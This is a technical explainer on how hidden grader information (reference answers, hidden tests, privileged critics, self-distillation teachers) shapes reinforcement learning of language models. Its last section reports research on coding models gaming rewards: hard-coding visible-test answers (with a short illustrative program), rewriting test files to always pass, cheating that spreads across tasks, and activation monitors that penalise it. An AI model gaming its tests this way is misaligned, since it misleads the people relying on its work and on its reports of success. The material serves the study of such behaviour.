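# Information that graders hold and language models lack during reinforcement learning

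## What a grader knows that the model does not

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader gives that output a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and they rely on it heavily for mathematics and programming. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

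The grader usually works from material that the policy does not receive, such as the stored answer to a mathematics problem or the tests that finished code has to pass. Any such material used in training or grading is called privileged information. Some researchers see it as a resource that can make training faster, while others see it as one reason why models guess with confidence.

### One step of training

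*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually full account of a large training run. At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions, sampling at random from its own probabilities so that the responses differ. A program then scores all 512. For mathematics, it compares the final answer, which the policy must put in a fixed place such as a box, with the correct one. For competition programming, it runs the code against a suite of test cases. A grader like this, which checks correctness against a fixed standard, is called a verifier. DeepSeek also rewarded the policy for putting its reasoning inside designated tags, but nothing in the scheme checks whether the reasoning is sound.

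The raw reward is a poor guide to how much the policy should change. A reward of 1 means little on a question that the policy nearly always gets right and a good deal on one that it nearly always gets wrong. Training therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect, and calls the remainder the advantage. In its simplest form the update to the policy's parameters $\theta$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, is

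$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response and $A$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average direction of the updates alone, because probabilities must sum to one: a push applied equally to every response cancels out. It only makes the updates less noisy.

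The older way to get a baseline is to train a critic, a second model that predicts the reward a partly written response will earn. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which uses the average reward of several responses to the same question. For response $i$ in a group,

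$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives advantages of roughly +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 responses are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question on that step. The full method also limits how far a single step can move the policy and adds a KL penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

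The group mean used as the baseline for each response includes that response's own reward. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that this hardly matters. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, including the response's own reward only multiplies the advantage by a constant, which is 15/16 for a group of 16.

DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps on a model that had no other training after pretraining. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The stored answers never entered the policy's input. The grader passes on one number per response. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), citing earlier work by Schulman and colleagues, states that each training episode supplies a constant number of bits of outside information, regardless of the response's length. With right-or-wrong scoring, that constant is at most one bit.

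### What graders hide

In mathematics, the hidden information is usually a reference answer, the stored correct answer that the grading program compares with the model's boxed answer. In programming, it is more often a set of unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code and check its output. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repairs, accepts a patch if it passes such tests. Tests that determine the reward but do not appear in the policy's input are called hidden tests.

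Some graders apply a list of criteria. For safety training, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines, then used them to train a reward model, which scores responses. The scores reflect the guidelines but don't include their text, so the language model being trained can lose reward for breaking a guideline it has never seen.

In tasks with many turns, the grader may have the solved state of a puzzle or environment, which the model cannot see. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a model to complete Sudoku puzzles one cell per turn. The model saw the puzzle and its own earlier moves, while the training software had the complete grid.

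The scoring rule can also be hidden from the model, even when nothing else is. Two graders might have the same reference answer, but one gives 0 for a mistake and the other deducts a point. When the policy's answer is probably wrong, "I don't know" is the better response under the second grader but gains nothing under the first. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that human exams with deductions, such as India's JEE, state the rule in their instructions, whereas language model tests that penalise errors have mostly left it out of the prompt.

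### Missing facts and unfinished work

The policy could have produced some of these hidden items unaided, but not others. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. They also asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the same model answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

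A grader could hold a reference answer to either question. The prompt already determines the answer to the question about letters, as it does for a sum, so a policy that works more carefully can earn full reward every time, and the grader's copy only confirms the result. A stranger's birthday cannot be worked out from a prompt that does not contain it. The policy either has the date in its parameters from pretraining or has to guess. Einstein's birthday appears in the training corpus many times, while other people's may appear once or never.

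An unstated specification is a harder case than a birthday because it is somebody's choice rather than a fact about the world that pretraining could have supplied. For example, a programming task may not say how to treat an empty list, but whoever wrote the tests has chosen one way. The policy can at best learn what test writers usually choose.

Whether a policy faces missing facts or unfinished work depends on its abilities, because an answer it cannot derive is as uncertain to it as one the prompt leaves out. Kalai and colleagues mention a request to decrypt a message, where the prompt may completely determine the plaintext although no feasible computation will recover it. Training can remove uncertainty about a derivable answer if it improves the policy's methods, as DeepSeek's AIME scores suggest it did in mathematics. But no method can derive a specification that exists only in the grader's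 files.

### Where hidden information enters training

Hidden information always enters training through the reward, which the grader computes from it. Developers can also give it to the critic, as in the Sudoku experiment, where the solved grid helps the critic judge an unfinished puzzle but is not shown to the policy. Or they can give it to a teacher whose responses the policy learns to imitate. The teacher is often the same model with the extra material in its prompt, which *PR-OPD* (2026) and other papers call self-distillation. For example, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) places hints from earlier successful attempts between tags marked as secret and instructs the model never to mention them, but reports that the instruction did not work.

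### The average over what the policy cannot see

Write $z$ for the hidden information and $R(x, y, z)$ for the reward that response $y$ earns on prompt $x$ when the grader holds $z$. Training maximises the average reward over prompts, hidden information and responses:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y,z)\big].$$

The policy draws $y$ from $x$ alone. Once the prompt is given, then, the hidden information has no further influence on which response appears, and one can average over $z$ before averaging over responses:

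$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\bar R(x,y)\Big], \qquad \bar R(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \mid x}\big[R(x,y,z)\big].$$

The second line no longer contains $z$, only $\bar R(x,y)$, the reward that a response earns on average across all the hidden information that could accompany the prompt. A policy can respond only to that average, so two graders with very different information but the same $\bar R$ favour exactly the same behaviour. Because the sum is a weighted average, no mixture of responses can beat giving all the probability to the single response with the highest $\bar R$.

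With right-or-wrong grading, the formula gives the probability that the policy solves a randomly drawn training problem, which is how Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write the objective in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Kalai and colleagues reach the same average by considering a test-taker who is unsure which answers are correct. They treat this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible graders, each with its own set of correct responses, and ask which response has the highest expected score.

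A small example shows the effect of the averaging. A task asks for a function that rounds a number "to the nearest integer" but doesn't specify how to round halves. One convention rounds halves up, so 2.5 becomes 3. Another, which Python's built-in function follows, rounds them to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The hidden tests include 2.5. The model assigns a 70% probability to the tests using the "up" convention and 30% to their using the "even" one. Suppose these probabilities match how often the tests for prompts of this kind use each convention.

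| What the policy does | Reward if tests want "up" | Reward if tests want "even" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "up" | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Writes "up" 70% of the time, "even" 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Always writes "even" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Asks which convention applies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed policy reflects the uncertainty accurately, in the sense that its responses vary in the same proportions as the tests. It still gets a lower average reward than the policy that always writes "up". If $q$ is the share of responses that write "up", the average reward is $0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$.

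GRPO's group mean pushes the policy in that direction without anyone intending it. Suppose the policy writes "up" 70% of the time and "even" 30%, the tests require them in the same proportions, and advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. When the tests require "up", the group mean is about 0.7, so "up" has an advantage of +0.3 and "even" has −0.7. When they require "even", the mean is about 0.3, and the advantages are −0.3 and +0.7. The average advantage across both cases is +0.12 for "up" and −0.28 for "even". Over many prompts, the policy drifts towards writing "up" every time, and its responses no longer show that there was a choice to make.

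Asking a question scores 0 here because the grader runs tests, and a question is not a program that can pass them. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that right-or-wrong evaluations give no credit for requesting clarification or expressing uncertainty, and they base an argument about guessing on it. The 0 comes from this grading setup, however. In a task with several turns, the policy could ask, receive an answer and then write the function, so asking could lead to the full score of 1. The developer could also state the convention in the prompt, which moves it from $z$ into $x$, or write tests that accept either result.

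During training, the weights in the average come from the tests that the developers actually use, not from the model's initial estimate of 70%. If 90% of the tests behind such prompts require "even", the policy will end up writing "even". Reinforcement learning can thus teach a policy a good deal about hidden information in general, such as what test authors tend to prefer and which phrases in a task go with which convention. The formula rules out only responding to the particular $z$ behind a new prompt when the prompt gives no clue to it.

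Copying a better-informed teacher does not overcome this limit. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a deliberately extreme case. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which all the digits are the same, and the student writes digits at random. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished string, repeats it throughout, and always succeeds. The student doesn't have that digit while it writes, so from its position the teacher's advice averages out to an equal chance of zero or one. The student already writes that way, so even exact imitation does not improve it.

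### When the policy memorises the hidden part

The averaging argument depends on $z$ being uncertain given $x$. It fails if training repeats a prompt with the same hidden tests each time. Only one $z$ then occurs for that prompt, so the average has a single term and the policy can learn which response is rewarded. For example, if the tests for one rounding task always require "even", a policy trained on that task often enough can write "even" there, receive a reward of 1, and still write "up" everywhere else.

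How quickly this can happen depends on the number of candidates. If a group of responses includes both rounding conventions, the rewards show immediately which one the grader accepts. For a birthday, a policy that guesses evenly among 365 dates and writes 16 responses has about a 4% chance of including the right one. If it keeps guessing evenly, its chance of hitting the right date at least once in a hundred passes over the question is about 99%. A long password would in practice never come up. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes a similar point about mistaken reference answers, stating that training can reinforce a wrong label only if the policy can produce it among its own samples.

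In two experiments, models trained repeatedly on the same problems learned something specific to those problems. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of mathematics problems for 20 passes. For the first five, success on the training problems and on separate validation problems rose together. After that, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06% while validation stayed at around 72%. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a model on a single problem. By step 1,860, the model's response to that problem mixed correct working with meaningless text, although a sample response to a test problem was still normal and its accuracy on the MATH500 test set was 74%. Neither result proves that the model stored the answers, since it may only have become more reliable at methods that suit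 those problems.

Mistaken reference answers offer a sharper test, because sound reasoning does not lead to them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With most models, the training reward fell as the share of wrong answers rose. With a Llama model on mathematics problems it barely moved, which the paper takes as evidence of memorisation. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found that a model fitted wrong answers more easily than right ones, but attributes this to the wrong answers coming from the model's own errors, which it already gave a high probability. If the same is true of the Llama result, the reward reinforced the model's existing mistakes more than it taught new answers.

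Large runs may allow less memorisation than these experiments do. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps covered the data only 1.6 times, with about 26 responses per question. An earlier study, *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), tested a less direct path, in which a reward model's training data leaks into the policy through the reward model's scores, and found little leakage. It gives two likely reasons, that the reward is a weak channel for this information and that training used a KL penalty.

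Even one pass of training can leave measurable traces of what the policy wrote. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions for a single pass, with rewards that depended only on the final answer. They collected false statements from the reasoning in responses with correct final answers, and later tested the models on those statements with multiple-choice questions. Recall of the false statements rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The grader had checked the final answer against its reference, but the update reinforced the whole response, including the false statements.

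## The view that hidden information can speed up training without changing its goal

Developers can give the grader's reference answer to the critic as well, which improves the critic's predictions of the reward and makes the updates less noisy. On this view, training still moves the policy toward the highest average reward that its own input allows, but does so more efficiently. A short proof supports this claim if the critic's extra information meets one condition.

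### Credit for individual tokens

A language model writes a response as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and receives a reward only at the end. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a 2,000-token solution goes wrong at token 900. The remaining 1,100 tokens may be correct arithmetic based on that error, but GRPO penalizes them as much as the error itself.

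A critic gives each token its own baseline, $V(h_t)$, by predicting the reward from the history $h_t$, which is the prompt and all the tokens before position $t$. The token's advantage is $R - V(h_t)$, where $R$ is the final reward. If the critic predicts 0.6 up to the mistake and 0.05 after it, and the final reward is 0, then the mistake has an advantage of −0.6 and the later tokens only −0.05. The correct tokens before the mistake also get about −0.6 in this response, but over many responses, successes that begin the same way cancel this out.

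All of this depends on the critic's prediction falling when the mistake occurs. The reference answer makes this easier because the critic only has to judge whether the working is heading towards a known result, whereas a critic with only the prompt and the partial response must check the mathematics itself.

### Why the extra information does not bias the update

Let $z$ be the hidden information, as before, and $y_t$ the token that the policy writes at position $t$. Subtracting a baseline $b(h_t, z)$ changes the average update by an amount proportional to

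$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(h_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big].$$

If $z$ and $y_t$ are independent once the history is given, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(h_t,z)\mid h_t\big]\cdot\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t).$$

Because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, the sum equals $\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t)$. The probabilities always add up to one, so this gradient is zero, whatever the baseline.

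A stored answer meets the condition. The policy draws each token from the history alone, so knowing the answer would not help anyone predict the token. Anything the token could have influenced may break the condition, so the critic cannot use later tokens, the reward the response actually earned, or an error message from running the finished code. If the critic had the earned reward, for example, it could predict that reward perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

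The same information can leak through the critic's training, because a critic that has already trained on a response might reproduce that response's reward from memory. To prevent this, Venkatraman and colleagues compute a response's advantages before adding the response to the critic's training data.

The condition allows the critic to use the other responses in the same group and their rewards, because the policy generated them independently. The average reward of those other responses is itself a privileged baseline of this kind, and it needs no trained critic.

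### How much noise it removes

For a critic that makes the best possible use of its input, extra information can never increase the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t,z])^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t])^2\big].$$

This follows from the law of total variance, which splits the uncertainty about the reward into two parts, neither of them negative:

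$$\text{Var}(R\mid h_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(R\mid h_t,z)\mid h_t\big]+\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t,z]\mid h_t\big).$$

The second part is what $z$ explains, and a critic that has $z$ can remove it.

In the earlier rounding task, the policy and the hidden tests each use "up" 70% of the time. Just before the policy chooses a convention, an ordinary critic predicts the average reward, 0.58. A critic that is given the tests' convention predicts 0.7 if it is "up" and 0.3 otherwise.

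| Policy writes | Tests want | How often | Reward | Advantage, ordinary critic | Advantage, privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 49% | 1 | +0.42 | +0.30 |
| up | even | 21% | 0 | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| even | even | 9% | 1 | +0.42 | +0.70 |
| even | up | 21% | 0 | −0.58 | −0.70 |

With either critic, the average advantages match those from the group mean, +0.12 for "up" and −0.28 for "even", so both critics reinforce the same behaviour equally. The prediction's average squared error falls slightly, from about 0.24 to 0.21.

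The privileged critic helps more after the choice. Once the policy has written "up", the ordinary critic's best prediction is 0.7, assuming the rest of the function is correct. Every remaining token then gets an advantage of +0.3 or −0.7, depending on test results that those tokens don't affect. The privileged critic predicts exactly 1 or 0, so the remaining tokens get an advantage of zero.

The inequality applies to errors in predicting the reward, which differ somewhat from noise in the update because some tokens move the parameters more than others. The privileged critic makes the update noisier at the rounding choice itself. If a single parameter sets the odds between the two conventions, the variance of its update rises from about 0.05 to about 0.07, because the rarer "even" responses move it most and now have larger advantages. A real critic may also use $z$ poorly. Venkatraman and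 colleagues caution that too much extra context can make its predictions worse.

### From simulated robots to partial clues

The method comes from robotics. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies in a physics simulator, which has the exact position and speed of every object. The policy received camera images, as it would on a real robot, while the critic received the simulator's state. In two of the tasks, this state was four numbers, compared with 30,000 for an image. The critic learned faster from the smaller input, which helped the policies improve. After training with randomised textures, lighting and camera positions, the policies could pick up, push and move a block on a real robot without any real-world training data.

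Those images showed almost the whole workspace, so the policy was missing little that the critic had. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, studied tasks in which an agent must gather and remember information. In one task, Heaven-Hell, the agent reaches a fork between heaven and hell, and it can learn which side is which by visiting a priest beforehand. A critic that receives only the current state has heaven's location but no record of whether the agent visited the priest. It therefore has to assign the same value in both cases, even though an agent that has visited the priest is more likely to reach heaven.

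Baisero and Amato prove that a critic of this kind is generally biased. When the policy has a memory, the value that the critic is supposed to learn may not be well defined. This result is consistent with the proof above, which allows any baseline that meets the condition. Many training methods subtract the critic's prediction as a baseline, but they also use its prediction for the next step in place of rewards that have not yet arrived, a shortcut known as bootstrapping. The next step depends on the action just taken, so errors in that prediction do not cancel out.

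To fix this, Baisero and Amato give the critic both the history and the state. The history determines what the agent will do next, and the state determines how the environment will respond. Averaging $V(h,s)$ over the possible states gives exactly $V(h)$. They tested this on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each configuration. Only the combined critic led to a policy that could solve either version of Heaven-Hell. On three other tasks, it matched a critic that had only the history.

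A language model's grader usually has only one answer or a few tests, not a complete state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to any signal that depends on the state, however partial. The signal can even be an expert's recommended action, as long as the critic uses it for prediction and the policy does not copy it. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state. The proof does not identify the useful signals, so the paper proposes two tests for finding them, one to run before training and one after. The proof also guarantees only that the objective is the same with either kind of critic. Two finite runs can still end with different policies, which is why a better critic is useful.

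### Privileged critics for language models

Venkatraman and colleagues applied the method to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They compared the group mean, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic. Both critics used the same training settings and hardware. The tasks were the Sudoku task described earlier, logic and reasoning problems generated automatically by Reasoning Gym, and CodeIO, in which the model predicts a program's output from its input or finds an input that would produce a given output.

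| Task | Extra information for the critic | Final training reward, highest first | Runs per method | Eight-GPU machines: group mean, critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, 1 response per problem | Correct answer | Privileged, ordinary | 2 | not run, 4 |
| Reasoning Gym, 8 responses | Correct answer | Privileged, ordinary, group mean | 2 | 2, 4 |
| CodeIO, 4 responses | The other 3 responses and their rewards | Privileged, group mean, ordinary | 3 | 3, 5 |
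| Sudoku, 4 responses | Solved grid | Privileged, group mean, ordinary | 3 | 4, 6 |

The privileged critic gave the best results every time, but by varying margins. When the policy wrote one response per Reasoning Gym problem, the two critics led to similar progress for much of the run, until progress with the ordinary critic levelled off. With eight responses per problem, the gap was smaller. In CodeIO, the gap widened as training went on, even though the privileged critic had only the policy's other attempts and no reference answer.

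Explained variance measures how much of the variation in rewards a critic predicts. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the same number every time. The privileged critic scored higher in all four settings. Its leads in explained variance and in reward were both smallest in Reasoning Gym with eight responses and largest in Sudoku. This pattern would be expected if better prediction improves training, but four settings are a small sample for establishing a correlation.

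Sudoku gained the most, probably because a half-filled grid is hard to judge. A digit that breaks no visible rule can still make the puzzle impossible to finish. The ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to predict success, while the privileged critic can compare the grid with the solution.

The solved grid produces this gain because a real critic is not ideal. An ideal critic would learn nothing from seeing it, since a proper Sudoku has only one solution, which the starting grid already determines. The inequality therefore does not explain the gain. Baisero and Amato similarly suggest that the state is a convenient feature that saves the critic from working out a good summary of the history.

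They also conjecture that a state drawn at random from those that fit the history would work just as well. This cannot be true for a baseline subtracted from the actual reward when the prompt does not determine $z$. In the rounding task, once the policy has written "up", a critic that is given a randomly drawn convention and treats it as the true one has an average squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.21 for a critic given no hint.

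These experiments give stronger evidence that the privileged critic outperforms the ordinary critic than that it outperforms the group mean. The two critics had equal computing resources, but each used two more eight-GPU machines than the group mean did. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the group mean to the critics only on the number of responses. They argue, but did not test, that larger groups would not have helped the group mean much. At a success rate of 50%, going from 8 to 16 responses lowers the baseline's standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13 and halves the number of problems in a fixed batch. The results are also training rewards from two or three runs of a small model, not accuracy on separate test problems.

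The main experiments use no bootstrapping, so the proof applies to them exactly. In a further test on Reasoning Gym, a very small amount of bootstrapping significantly raised the rewards with both critics, but bootstrapping biases the update unless the critic is perfect. Developers who want the best results may therefore accept a slightly weaker guarantee.

The ordinary critic may have struggled in some cases because its predictions were poor early in training. Venkatraman and colleagues also tried TETHER, which starts from the average reward of the other responses and shifts weight to an ordinary critic as the critic's predictions improve. In Sudoku, TETHER beat the ordinary critic but not the group mean. Giving the critic the solved grid helped more than phasing the critic in gradually.

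### When the critic's ranking replaces the reward

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses collaborative tasks in which the prompt lacks information that the policy needs. The policy receives a rough description of a Python function, without details such as how to handle edge cases. It can question a simulated user, a language model that has the reference code, for up to ten rounds. The final function earns a reward of 1 if it passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 6.9% of the tasks when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could ask questions first.

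Zhou and colleagues train in two stages, both on stored conversations. First, a critic with access to the reference code learns to score each turn by comparing successful and unsuccessful conversations about the same task. Then, for each turn, the policy writes 16 candidate messages and the critic ranks them. The training software picks one message from the top half and one from the bottom half, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the first more likely relative to the second.

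On 1,000 test tasks, the resulting policy succeeded 40.4% of the time. Without the reference code, the same method reached only 31.2%. The standard error on that difference is about 2 percentage points, so the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain it. A DPO variant with no critic reached 34.4%, so, as in CodeIO and Sudoku, a critic without the extra information did worse than no critic. The critic's form also mattered, as success fell from 40.4% to 36.2% when Zhou and colleagues had it predict a score through a newly added output layer.

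SWEET-RL shows that privileged information can help a critic on problems the policy has not trained on. The unbiasedness proof does not cover its method, because the proof assumes that a prediction is subtracted from the real reward. SWEET-RL replaces the reward with the critic's ranking, which also discards the size of the differences.

Suppose that guessing "up" in the rounding task succeeds 70% of the time, while asking first succeeds 90% whichever convention applies, so asking is better on average. When the tests require rounding up, a critic that has access to them gives the guess a value of 1 and the question 0.9. It therefore ranks the guess first in 70% of cases, and training with DPO on those pairs would favour guessing. Zhou and colleagues' policies improved substantially, so any such effect did not outweigh the benefits in their tasks.

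### Copying a teacher that has the answer

Self-distillation uses the hidden information more directly. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the policy first writes a response as usual. The same model then reads that response again with feedback in its prompt, such as an error message or an earlier successful attempt. With the feedback, the model acts as a teacher: at each position, its probabilities for the next token may differ from those that the policy had without it. Training moves the policy, now the student, towards the teacher's probabilities. For a possible token $y$ at position $t$, with feedback $f$, the advantage is

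$$A_t(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The token becomes more likely if the feedback makes the model favour it, and less likely if the feedback counts against it.

This lets the method use information that an unbiased critic cannot, including an error message produced by the response being evaluated. It can also learn from a group in which every attempt failed, where GRPO's advantages are all zero. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched the improved GRPO's final score after a quarter as many responses. Hübotter and colleagues made training more stable by changing the teacher only gradually and using a symmetric measure of the difference between teacher and student.

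Copying the teacher does change the goal of training, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out. Suppose the teacher in the rounding task always follows the convention in the hidden tests. A student that matches the teacher's average probabilities will write "up" only 70% of the time and earn 0.58 on average, whereas training on the reward alone leads to 0.70, the best available reward. The result depends on how the method measures the difference between student and teacher. Hübotter and colleagues' basic formula uses the reverse KL divergence. With that measure and a fixed teacher that is 99% sure of the convention, the student would write "up" about 86% of the time and earn about 0.65, which is still below 0.70.

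The teacher may also correct mistakes the student had no way to avoid. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' illustrations, the prompt asks for a function that returns "all numbers from 1 to n". The student includes $n$, the feedback is that it should not, and the teacher's probabilities identify the mistake. But nothing in the prompt suggests leaving $n$ out. A student that copies this correction learns to follow a preference it cannot see, and may apply it to later prompts where including $n$ is right.

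*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, attributes the harm to the kind of information the teacher receives. The review describes experiments with models that reason at length before answering. A teacher that already has the solution has nothing left to work out, so the student learns to skip reasoning it will need later. Error messages reveal less and leave the teacher several possible lines of reasoning, which may be one reason Hübotter and colleagues' method does well with them. *MASS* (2026) adds that a student can become too specialised in the reasoning patterns of its training domain.

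A student's results can improve for reasons other than the hidden information. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) compared teachers that had worked solutions with teachers that had only the problem, using Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics. The teachers without solutions often did as well or better. The largest gains came when a teacher that reasoned at length supervised a student that answered without writing out its reasoning, and the solution contributed little to this pattern.

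### What a better critic leaves in place

An unbiased critic does not change which behaviour the reward favours, even if nobody wanted that behaviour. In the rounding task, training still moves the policy towards writing "up" every time, and less noisy updates may only get it there sooner.

The same applies to a question about a stranger's birthday. A critic given the date can detect a wrong guess as soon as the policy writes the wrong month. But if "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong date, guessing still has a higher average reward, and no unbiased baseline can change that. Developers would have to change the reward to favour abstention.

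## The view that tests should be hidden from coding models

Hiding the tests from a coding model can change which programs earn the reward, whereas a better critic leaves the reward unchanged. A model that has the tests in its prompt can write a program that handles only those few cases, and passing the tests is then poor evidence that the program works.

### Programs that work only on the visible tests

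Suppose a task asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the prompt shows two tests. The list `[1, 2, 4]` should give 6, and the list `[3, 5]` should give 0. This program passes both:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    if numbers == [1, 2, 4]:
        return 6
    return 0
```

It gives the wrong sum for almost any other list with an even number in it. Programmers call this hard-coding, because the program contains the expected answers instead of computing them. The example is invented, but it fits the definition of cheating that *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies to ordinary programming tasks. The paper counts a program as cheating if it copies values from the visible tests or returns a fixed value chosen to satisfy them.

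If the visible tests alone decide the reward, a hard-coded program and a correct one earn the same amount, so training has no reason to prefer the correct one. On a hard task the hard-coded program is also much easier to find. Hidden tests break the tie. Suppose the grader draws $k$ test inputs at random, and a program handles a share $p$ of all possible inputs correctly. The program passes every test with probability

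$$P(\text{pass}) = p^k.$$

A program that is right on 90% of inputs passes all ten such tests about 35% of the time, while the hard-coded one almost never does. Only a program that is right on every input is guaranteed the full reward.

### How the cheating starts and spreads

Khalifa and colleagues built a task in which they could measure cheating exactly. It uses the Countdown game, where a player combines a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 5 and 8 and a target of 42 could answer 8 × 5 + 2. The model receives one file with the problem and a blank for the expression, and another with the test. It can rewrite both files, and it earns the reward if the test file returns True. The researchers separately check the expression against the original problem but don't use that result in training. A response counts as cheating if it passes the test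 file but fails the researchers' check.

The policy can easily cheat by rewriting the test so that it always returns True, or by changing the target to 15 and submitting 2 + 5 + 8.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test file, so they kept the successful cheats too. These made up fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples, or about 1.2%. After reinforcement learning, two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated on more than 96% of problems, and their honest performance fell as the cheating spread. A Llama model of similar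 size had the same preparation, but its cheating rate stayed near zero.

The habit carried over to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, although the models had been trained with reinforcement learning only on Countdown. The researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. The models hard-coded answers to the visible tests, which they had not practised in Countdown. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

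Much of this supports protecting the tests more than hiding them. If the grader had kept its own copies of the two Countdown files, neither trick would have worked, even if the model could see both files. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a rough comparison in *HACKTRACE*. They asked Qwen3-8B, before any reinforcement learning, to make a visible test pass. It took a shortcut in 19.5% of attempts when it could edit the test file and in 0.9% when it could only read the file. The two sets of problems differed, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

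Write protection does nothing against hard-coding, however. The 0.9% also describes a model that had not yet been rewarded for passing those tests.

### Training on one visible test

Jiang and colleagues tested such a reward in a small experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on simple Python problems, showing it one test per problem and hiding the rest. The reward was 1 for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for code length. The hidden tests were used only to measure the result. Ten runs used this reward alone. Ten more also subtracted a penalty whenever a monitor, a classifier applied to the model's internal activations, flagged cheating.

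| After 120 steps, on 60 new problems | Visible-test reward only | With monitor penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the visible test, mean of ten runs | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Passed all tests, mean of ten runs | 1.2% | 28.5% |
| Runs with a gap above 30 percentage points | 7 | 2 |
| Runs that passed almost no visible tests | 2 | 1 |
| Other runs | 1 | 7 |

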